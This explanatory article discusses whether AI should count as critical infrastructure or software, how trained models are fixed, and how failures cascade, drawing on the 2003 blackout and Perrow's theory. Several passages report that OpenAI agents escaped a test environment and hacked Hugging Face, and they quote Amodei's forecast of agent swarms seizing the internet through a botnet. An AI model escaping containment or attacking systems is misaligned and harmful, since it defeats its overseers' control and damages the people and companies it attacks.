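# AI systems as critical infrastructure or as software, and how their failures can spread

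## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for the systems a country can least do without, such as its power grid, water supply and hospitals. The United States government recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and assigns a federal agency to each. Artificial intelligence (AI) is not one of the sixteen. During 2026 several groups in Washington argued that it should be, because so much of the other infrastructure now depends on it. Others replied that AI is code, and that laws should address what people do with the code.

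By autumn both sides had well-known advocates. In June the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposed a new critical infrastructure sector consisting only of AI data centres. In August *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further and urged the President to declare AI a sector of its own. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, argued the opposite on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He said that safety is a matter for engineers and not for lawyers, because what the industry builds is a computing system, though a complicated one. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) quotes him at length. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, contrasts him with Dario Amodei, chief executive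 of the AI company Anthropic, who wants the industry to check its own record.

The two sides of the dispute have different kinds of failure in mind. A power station failure can affect people who have never heard of the station, and it can't be fixed within a few hours. When an app fails, its maker releases a patch or someone turns it off. Each comparison fits different parts of AI quite well, and the term "AI system" is loose enough to cover all of them.

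### The model, the data centre and the integration

The model is the trained AI itself, a file of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to calculate an output for each input. The file does nothing until a computer runs it. The data centre is the building where the model runs, with its chips, cooling and very large electricity supply. The integration is the connection between the model and other systems that act on its outputs, such as a calendar, a payment system or a valve.

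A hospital that uses a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's machines, depends on all three. UChicago Medicine, for instance, was to be among the first customers to try Salesforce's new model, Koa, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). Koa handles customer relations and is not used to treat patients. Salesforce adapted it from an open Nvidia model and runs it entirely within its own systems.

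Suppose, then, that some hospital uses a hosted model to sort patients' messages and book their appointments, and that the model has a flaw: it misreads dates. The supplier can correct the model or go back to last month's version, and the hospital can move to a competitor if it loses patience. That is how people deal with software. (The flaw will probably turn up at other customers too, since they use copies of the same file.)

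Now suppose that the model is fine but the data centre loses power. A patch can't fix this. The hospital loses its booking service, and the building's other users lose theirs, until the electricity returns or the supplier moves the work elsewhere. This is much closer to the failure of a power station. How serious it is depends partly on the hospital. The outage is a nuisance if the clerks can go back to the telephone for a day, but more serious if the hospital no longer employs enough of them.

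Finally, suppose the hospital connects the same model, in the same data centre, to the pumps that deliver drugs. An error that once produced a wrongly booked appointment can now injure a patient before a nurse notices it. In this one hospital, a sensible person could call the model software and the data centre infrastructure, and say that the status of the integration depends on what the model is connected to.

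The proposals differ in what they would cover. The American Security Project wants the new status for the buildings. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include the models and their weights, the data centres, the specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. But the group's proposed sector consists of organisations and facilities whose primary purpose is AI, so the hospital's pumps would fall outside it. This is a little odd, because the spread of AI into hospitals and banks is a large part of the group's case. In the group's announcement, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice lists health care first among the industries that now depend on AI.

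Bob Kolasky, who used to run the National Risk Management Center at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), writes in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* that the companies that make the models are only one part of AI infrastructure. Running a model also draws on the energy, water, telecommunications, manufacturing and information technology sectors, all of which are already on the government's list of critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column on the same site, warns that machine learning is not always predictable, and that this could cause a national crisis once operators build the technology into the power grid or air traffic control.

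### Critical infrastructure and agents

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety.

The definition concerns the loss of a system, so it fits a data centre that goes offline much better than a system that stays on and does damage. The American Security Project has the first danger in mind when it writes of "continuity of compute", meaning keeping AI data centres running through attacks and accidents. Some members of Congress are concerned about the second. *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (Bao, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland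 Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of running out of control with catastrophic results. A country may well want both to keep AI systems running and to be able to turn them off, as it does with power stations, but these are different concerns and easy to confuse.

The second worry is mostly about agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as producing text. The model receives a task and writes a command, perhaps to search a database or send a message. An ordinary program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent is therefore an unusually active form of integration, because no person needs to look at the steps in between. The American Security Project reports that more than half of federal agencies are adopting such systems.

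### Cascading failure and runaway failure

In a cascading failure, one part's breakdown causes others to break down in turn. This happened in the United States in late 2026, when air traffic stopped nationwide. According to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate hearing on 2 December that the cause was an improperly configured router, a device that directs data on a computer network. The article also reports a congressional aide's recollection that people slept in airports for a weekend. The aircraft were apparently in working order, but they could not fly because something they depended on had failed, so passengers could not travel.

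The cause is not entirely settled. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, repeats a report that companies' hurried patches for security holes found by AI caused outages in aviation and banking that autumn. He seems to mean the same series of failures. The two accounts may be compatible, since a rushed change can leave a router badly configured, and in both accounts the failure cascaded.

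A runaway failure keeps making itself worse until something outside it stops it. A bank run is a clear example. When a few depositors withdraw their money, the bank becomes weaker, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw theirs. The run continues until the bank closes or a central bank lends it enough to reassure depositors.

A cascade differs from a runaway failure in what keeps it going, not in its size. A cascade spreads along existing dependencies and ends when it has reached everything that depended, directly or indirectly, on the broken part. In a runaway failure, each round of damage helps to produce the next. A cascade can be enormous, as when a router failure grounds a nation's aircraft, and a runaway failure can be small, as when a manager stops a bank run in the first hour. The difference also affects repair. Fixing the router at least starts to get the aircraft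 flying again, but persuading the first nervous depositor to go home does not help the bank once a queue has formed outside.

People who warn about AI use both ideas, often without saying which one they mean. The American Security Project writes of cascading shutdowns when a data centre's cooling fails, and of cascading failures in the grid when a data centre's demand for power suddenly jumps or drops. In September, Amodei warned of a runaway failure instead. Two months earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had discovered that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked a private company. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would grow as AI became more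 powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quotes him and President Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Amodei's warning is a forecast, which evidence about routers and cooling systems can neither confirm nor refute.

### Three questions that people merge

Much of the argument conflates three questions: what kind of thing AI is, how its failures behave, and what legal status it should have. Answering one does not settle the others.

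A system can run on software and still be infrastructure. The telephone network is widely regarded as infrastructure, and the exchanges that route its calls are computers whose code engineers patch like any other. The American list of critical infrastructure even has a sector for information technology, so a person can agree with Huang that AI is software and still think it belongs on the list. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, says he believes the most advanced models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or under an existing one such as information technology.

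Whether a system is called software or infrastructure also doesn't determine how far its failures will spread. In 2024 a fault at CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed computers around the world and disrupted thousands of flights, even though the company could patch its software. A village well is infrastructure, but when its pump breaks, only the village is affected.

An industry can behave like critical infrastructure without qualifying for the legal status. CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector: its members must provide a common function, its disruption must be debilitating for the country, existing rules must be failing to manage sector-wide risks, and the sector must stand to gain from the coordination that the status brings. Only the second test is about failure. The last two are about government, and an industry whose breakdowns would be terrible might not meet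 them because other laws already managed its risks well.

Huang's use of the word "infrastructure" shows that its meaning can shift. About two weeks before Dreamforce, Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published Bao's article, ran a headline saying he had compared AI to water and electricity, as infrastructure that every country must build. This need not be a contradiction, because infrastructure in that sense is something worth investing in, and a person can want a lot of it without wanting a federal agency to supervise it.

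### The main positions

Americans for Responsible Innovation and others who want the broadest designation argue that the government must protect AI as a whole because so many sectors now rely on a handful of models. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay on the site QOSHE, similarly asks Congress to designate AI systems and their supply chains as critical infrastructure, so that CISA can set and enforce minimum security requirements. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* also calls for designation now, but as a way to release resources and improve recovery, not as a "regulatory hammer".

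The American Security Project sees the buildings that house AI data centres as the weak point. Federal agencies and other essential services increasingly depend on these data centres, and no single federal agency is responsible for protecting them.

Huang argues that existing laws are enough and that the market already punishes companies that release unsafe products. He thinks a company that lacks confidence in a product should hold it back. Trump reached a similar conclusion about new rules but gave a different reason, that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

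Another approach is to govern AI by its uses within existing sectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, is writing guidance for operators who use AI in fields such as energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agencies responsible for each sector have also had to assess the risks of AI within it, and GAO, the auditing office of Congress, has found their assessments incomplete.

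Some critics object to the legal category itself. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that critical infrastructure policy is unfit for regulating AI because it is so broad and unevenly run. Boguslaw objects on political grounds, citing sources who expect the designation to serve mainly to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI companies.

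Lastly, Amodei wants rules for developing the most powerful models, however the industry is classified. In his latest proposal, he asks for a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build the next generation of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally.

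## Whether a trained model is software

Huang's view of AI has a well-known predecessor in that of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has put billions of dollars into AI companies. In June 2023 he called AI "math – code – computers" and said that people build, own and control it. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him on the fear that AI might decide to kill humanity. He considers this a category error because AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival.

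### The case for calling it software

Andreessen later drew a political conclusion. According to *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024), he tweeted in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." This may mean that AI is only calculation and therefore nothing to be afraid of, or that a government can't restrict AI without restricting what people calculate, write and publish. The second claim is about the harm rules would do, and it could be true even if AI were dangerous.

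Andreessen's firm, a16z, mostly takes the second view. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate code for how manufacturers make hammers. The speakers in a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* add that rules on development are hard to define and easy to get round, and that even the definition of AI is unstable.

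In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas notes that nobody regulates software as such, and he thinks AI should be treated the same way. A student's tic-tac-toe program needs no inspector, but a program that controls a nuclear reactor does, and in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides one. The Federal Aviation Administration does the same for software in aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration for software in medical devices, and the Federal Communications Commission for telecommunications. Each agency considers what the software controls and what could go wrong there. Arkoudas thinks a single regulator for all "risky" AI would be as impractical as one for all risky code.

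He discusses several ways in which AI might be unusual, such as the range of its abilities and its dependence on historical data, but argues that being different does not by itself justify stricter rules. He also points out that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI has. That was surely right in 2024, the year of the CrowdStrike failure, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary software had been running banks and airlines for decades, while the new models had barely come into use. A fair comparison would measure the damage from each relative to the amount of similar work each had been used for, which would be very hard to calculate.

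### Narayanan and Kapoor on where safety lies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, reach similar conclusions without relying on the word "software". They first stated the argument in full in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into clicking a harmful link. Suppose someone asks a model for a message about an urgent project deadline. The email is harmless by itself, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write any phishing email would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Existing defences, such as email filters and lists of dangerous addresses, are better.

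Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as training a model to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. This matters for failures such as a misread date, which involve no criminal and which no email filter will catch. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

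The pair developed the position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" means that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but stayed under human control. The essay contrasts two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open weights (model files that anyone may download). Resilience means preparing society to absorb harm from any source and keep working.

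Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because nonproliferation depends on a few points of control. If a model's weights leak or a rival trains an equally good model, there may be few other defenses. Restriction also leaves fewer models on the market, so more applications share each model's weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could infect many of them.

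They restated the argument in May 2026 in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. Thompson accepted much of their economic account but thought the risks were abnormal, because AI develops abilities its makers don't know about. He considered that a reason for extraordinary government action.

In the restatement, also on the site of the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such action would have large downsides and achieve little. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep its restrictions effective, a government would therefore have to keep extending its control over what people may publish.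 Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once tried this with encryption software, imposing export controls and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer. Protesters wore the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the history of computer security as the better model. After worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies got better at patching, tested their programs automatically and paid outsiders who reported security holes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this period was painful, since for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that limiting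 access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

Events in July gave them some support. The escaped OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Trump administration had made those companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. It used Chinese models instead. So a restriction meant to stop attackers hindered a defender. But the main attacker was a closed prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and better access to released models would not have prevented the attack from starting.

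The position has shifted a little since then. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described training models to behave well as one defence among many in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and said that resilience must become central. They now take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

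### The replies from Amodei and Manheim

At a conference in November 2024, Amodei answered Andreessen that the brain is "just math" too, because a neuron adds up signals and fires. By that reasoning, he said, nobody should have been afraid of Hitler. This refutes the claim that calculation can't be dangerous, since a description that fits everything can't show that one thing is safe. It doesn't address the other claim, about the downsides of restrictions. Hays also reports that Amodei conceded the models of 2024 were not clever or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, but less than two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

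David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) goes further and disputes that a trained model is software at all. He argues that people write software by deciding what they want a computer to do and giving it instructions, but that nobody writes a model this way. Developers choose a structure and a body of data, and an algorithm then "grows" the model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its outputs resemble the data. The algorithm is software, but the numbers are not, because no one chose them or has even looked at them all. Manheim compares them to a wedding photograph, which a computer can store and edit but nobody would call a program.

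Readers of the essay objected that a model can't do anything without a program to run it, so an AI system is software plus data. Manheim replied that people who discuss AI want to know what controls its output, which is the weights. Another reader suggested that AI is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. That description is true, but it is a poor starting point for explaining an AI system's behavior, just as chemistry is a poor starting point for explaining why a colleague is angry.

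Much of this disagreement is about terminology. The useful part of Manheim's argument is about repair, where trained models and conventional software differ regardless of what they are called.

### Fixing a program and fixing a model

In the first version of the hospital booking example, an ordinary program misreads the dates. A patient writes 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the program books 4 March.

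The first step is to find the fault. The program has a specification, even if it is only an instruction to read the day first. The programmer can turn this into a unit test, which gives the program one input and compares the result with the right answer. If the program doesn't read 03/04 as 3 April, it is wrong. A model has no comparable specification. Its developer probably never asked for it to read dates, and it gained the ability through training. Testers usually give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and count the correct answers. If it reads 985 out of 1,000 dates correctly, they may well be pleased, and no one treats the fifteen errors as proof that the model is broken.

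The hospital can write its own date test for the model, but a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program. A program that reads 03/04 correctly will normally read 05/06 correctly too, because the same line of code handles both, whereas a model's answer may depend on the rest of the patient's message.

Testing has missed real faults in this way. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The validation data contained the same clue, so the test couldn't expose the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot,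 which behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

An engineer then locates the cause in the program by following the date through the code to the line that puts the month first. A large model has no such line, because its errors come from a calculation over an enormous number of weights, many of which also help to produce correct answers. Investigators can sometimes trace a fault to the data, as with the antibiotics, but the sepsis tool worked from separate, named inputs that a person could check. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an investigation that resembles an accident inquiry more than a search for a faulty line, in which investigators reconstructed what the agents had done and asked why the safeguards had failed.

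To repair ordinary software, an engineer edits the faulty line and rebuilds the program. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training algorithm, but Manheim notes that developers generally leave these alone. Instead, they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour, or they change the prompt, the written instructions it receives with each request. The hospital might add a sentence to the prompt saying that the day comes first. It could also stop using the model for this task and have patients pick a date from an on-screen calendar, which is an ordinary software fix and probably the best of the three.

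Finally, someone has to test the result. For the program, the engineer reruns the failed test and all the old ones. Passing them doesn't prove that the program is correct, but the change is visible, and a colleague can work out what else depends on that line. Fine-tuning alters weights that the model also uses for other work. Arkoudas describes a severe form of this problem, "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a series of new tasks gradually loses what it learned before. Developers routinely fine-tune models and often improve them, but a model that scores better on dates may have become worse at reading drug names, so the tester has to check that separately.

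Manheim compares models with software at its best. Plenty of commercial code has no proper specification, and one of his readers pointed out that nobody can predict all the ways in which the image-processing techniques inside a modern camera will interact. Models and software therefore differ only in degree in how hard it is to detect a fault, but they differ much more in how hard it is to trace the fault to its source. Even bad code is a set of instructions that a patient engineer can read.

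### Copying, rollback and withdrawal

In other respects a model behaves like software. Its weights stay fixed once training ends, as Arkoudas stresses, so it doesn't keep learning from its users. Anyone who has the weights file can make a perfect copy. A supplier that hosts a model can replace the file on its own machines, and every customer gets the new version without doing anything.

Rollback is also easy, and it doesn't require locating the fault. The supplier can restore last month's file without knowing why the new version misreads dates. But the old faults return with the old file, and customers who have rewritten their prompts for the new version may have to change them again. A rollback also doesn't undo anything the model has already done, so the patients with the wrong appointments still have them until somebody telephones.

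The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw it by no longer running it, but a developer that has published open weights can't withdraw them, because the copies are on other people's computers and work without the developer's help. If Nvidia discovered a serious flaw in the open model behind Salesforce's Koa, for example, it could publish a corrected version and urge everyone to switch. Salesforce would then have to download the new file, adapt it again and repeat its tests, and a less careful user might never hear of the problem. A developer can't withdraw stolen weights either, and the thief is unlikely to want a corrected version.

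Open weights can't be recalled because information is easy to copy, which is also why the government couldn't recall encryption code once it was on T-shirts. People can switch off a hosted service but not published software, so it doesn't follow that they can switch AI off just because it is only software.

### What this means for risk

The software comparison is fairly reassuring for a hosted model, because the supplier can stop a fault quickly once somebody notices it. But noticing may take a while. A wrongly booked appointment, for example, looks like any other until the patient turns up on the wrong day.

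The comparison is misleading about what happens after the repair. Patching a program usually removes the bug, while patching a model usually only makes the mistake less frequent. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the date errors from fifteen in a thousand to three, and the hospital handles 2,000 dates a day. Wrong bookings then fall from about thirty a day to about six, which clerks can cope with. Six errors a day would be intolerable if the same model were setting doses on drug pumps, so Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on the setting survives Manheim's criticism. His criticism in fact strengthens it, because if no one can be sure that a fault has gone from the model, the hospital needs protection outside it.

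One of Manheim's critics describes what that protection could look like. Engineers already assume that any part may fail, so they add a second one. The critic's example is Tesla's Cybertruck, which has two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. If each set fails once in 10,000 drives, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same drive only once in 100 million. Similarly, ordinary code could monitor a model's confidence, check whether the situation resembles the training data, and apply the brakes if either looks wrong. Manheim accepts that engineers can analyse AI systems this way, but says they need to start from the ways models actually fail.

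The arithmetic supports his point, but it works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of one model that read the same message will tend to make the same mistake, so the second copy adds little safety. A different model may help more, though perhaps less than its designers hope if both models learned from similar data. The watching program has a weakness too, because someone has to measure the model's confidence on some set of examples, and a model can look good on those examples but do worse on others, as Epic's tool did.

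Neither label settles how much regulation AI needs. Arkoudas's own list includes reactor software, which counts against Andreessen because it is math and code and the government still restricts it, just as it restricts aircraft software through certification. But Arkoudas is right that Manheim's distinction doesn't by itself justify a new regulator. Photographs aren't software either, and that isn't a reason to create a federal agency for them.

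The approach that Arkoudas and a16z favour has a gap, because rules about use work best when a product has a recognisable use, such as flying an aircraft or giving a drug. The prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face had no customers and belonged to no sector. OpenAI was still testing it, without the safeguards on its public products. Hacking was already illegal, so the law could deal with the damage afterwards, but none of the four agencies on Arkoudas's list would have had an obvious reason to inspect the test beforehand.

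## How failures spread and when they run away

A law that punishes damage after the fact may be enough if the damage stays small. Whether it stays small depends mainly on how many further failures each failure causes and how quickly they follow.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Engineers can use R for failures too, as the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Suppose that a computer in a hospital crashes, and that on average every second crash brings down one more computer, so that R is 0.5. The first crash leads on average to half a crash in the next round, a quarter in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first crash, is

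1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which comes to 2. When R is 0.9 the expected total is 10, and when R is 0.99 it is 100. A small change in R therefore matters much more near 1 than lower down. Cutting R from 0.99 to 0.9 saves ninety failures per incident, while an equal cut from 0.5 saves about 0.3 of a failure.

The average is a poor guide to the typical incident. If R is 0.9 and each failure causes others independently and at random, about 41% of incidents end with the first failure. Fewer than 2% exceed a hundred failures, but those account for about a third of all failures. So an operator who has seen half a dozen harmless incidents can't conclude that R is comfortably low.

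When R is above 1, the sum is infinite and the formula no longer applies. The failure can then keep spreading until it has no more computers to reach or someone disconnects the network. If R is 1.5, about four outbreaks in ten still die out by chance, most of them in the first few rounds.

R also changes during an incident. It drops when engineers patch or disconnect machines, and it drops by itself once most vulnerable machines have crashed.

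### Why speed matters as much as R

R counts failures per round, but the time people have to respond also depends on how long a round lasts, which varies enormously. In a nuclear reactor, the standard example, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. At steady power, each fission leads on average to exactly one more, a condition physicists call criticality. Suppose the reactor is 0.1% above criticality, so that R is 1.001.

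Most neutrons emerge immediately, and in a typical water-cooled reactor a generation of these prompt neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, one second would contain 10,000 generations. With each generation 1.001 times as large as the last, the power would grow about 22,000-fold in that second, but heat or an explosion would stop the reaction first.

But about 0.65% of the neutrons come from the decay of fission products and appear, on average, some 13 seconds late. They lengthen the average generation to about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 × 13). At about twelve generations a second, the reactor's power grows by a little over 1% a second. A fuller calculation, which gives each group of delayed neutrons its own delay, puts the growth at just under 2% a second, which is slow enough for an operator to control. R is still 1.001, so the slower growth comes entirely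 from the delay. If R goes more than 0.65% above 1, the delay no longer limits the growth, because the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing on their own.

AI failures also vary in speed. A wrong booking may take days to cause harm, but an agent may act on its own mistake within seconds.

### When the survivors take up the load

A failure can also spread without damaging anything directly. Suppose ten generators share a town's demand and each runs at 85% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine take up its load and run at 94%. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%. If each then shuts down to prevent damage, the town loses all ten.

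The first failure causes no others and the second causes eight, so no single value of R describes this system. An engineer who tested it by switching off one generator at a time would miss the problem, because the system copes with any single loss. To survive two failures, the ten generators have to run at 80% or less, and to survive three, at 70% or less, which means paying for equipment that usually stands idle. The alternative is to cut demand after two failures by half a generator's worth, about 6% of the town's customers, but somebody has to do it before the other eight generators trip.

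Failures get worse when two networks depend on each other. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that a power cut can take down internet connections, and losing those connections can cause further power cuts. Buldyrev and colleagues, motivated by a 2003 blackout in Italy, worked out the mathematics in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010).

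In one model of interdependent networks, each node depends on a partner in the other network and works only while its partner works and it is linked to its own network's main cluster. When random failures remove nodes from the first network, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts off more nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail. For random networks with an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until about 75% of its nodes fail at random, but an interdependent pair collapses once random failures remove about 39% of the nodes in one network. The pair also collapses suddenly, while a single network's main cluster shrinks gradually. Just below the 39% threshold, nearly a third of the pair's nodes still work after the failures have spread, and just above it almost none do.

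Real networks are less fragile than this, because a power station doesn't usually depend on a single communications node with no backup. In *Interdependent Networks* (2010), Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly if few enough nodes depend on the other network. The main lesson of this work, more than its percentages, is that two linked networks can look healthy until shortly before they collapse.

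Kolt and colleagues describe a hypothetical loop of this kind involving AI. If AI systems ran the water supply that cools AI data centres, a fault in the AI systems or the water supply could damage both. The loop would require each to depend strongly on the other.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, load moved from one failing power line to the next across northern Ohio while a software fault kept the operators from noticing (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, 2004).

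Shortly after 2:14 pm, the alarm program failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. The operators' screens didn't show the failure, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, the operators found no alarm for it. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator could give little help because its own monitoring tool wasn't working for much of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the tool's automatic updates to fix a problem, then gone to lunch without switching them back on.

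Power lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath several of its lines. At 3:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and shut down, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. The current moved to other lines. At 3:32 a second line, at 88% of its rating, sagged into a tree, and at 3:41 a third did the same at 93%. Smaller lines took up the load, and sixteen of them failed in about half an hour.

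According to the Task Force, by about 3:46 the only step that might still have prevented the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody tried it. Just before 4:06 another major line shut down under the overload, and after that the failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The blackout cut off around 61,800 megawatts of demand, about forty times what FirstEnergy might have cut to prevent it.

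Because of the software fault, which didn't itself overload any lines, people missed their chance to act during the hour when the failure was spreading slowly, and the last seven minutes were too fast for them to intervene. GE Energy, which had supplied the alarm program, later traced the fault to a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes try to change the same data at once. Its engineers needed weeks to find it, which suggests that ordinary code can be nearly as hard to diagnose as a trained model. Once they found it, though, they could write a patch.

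### Perrow's two axes and Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow had developed a theory of such accidents two decades earlier, in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry, summarises the theory, which classifies systems along two axes, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Parts may sit close together or serve several purposes, and instruments may give only indirect information. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another.

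A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps can't wait, they have to happen in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a short review on the site of the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

Each property can occur without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it breaks, people understand what happened even if they can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. Perrow worries about systems that have both properties, such as nuclear plants, where small failures can combine in a way that baffles the operators and then spread before the operators work out what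 is happening.

His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

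Cooling water was now escaping without the operators' knowledge. Their instruments suggested the circuit held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, as their training required. About two hours later, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. More than half the core melted, but very little radioactive material escaped. Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before, that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

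He calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the accident comes from the way the system is built, so trying harder won't rule it out; it doesn't mean that such accidents are frequent. Most accidents instead happen because a part breaks, and people could have prevented those. Safety devices are only a partial answer, because each one adds something else that can fail or mislead.

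Perrow also thinks that such systems are almost impossible to organise well. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but complexity requires the people closest to the equipment to decide for themselves. He concludes that society should abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

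### Perrow's theory applied to AI

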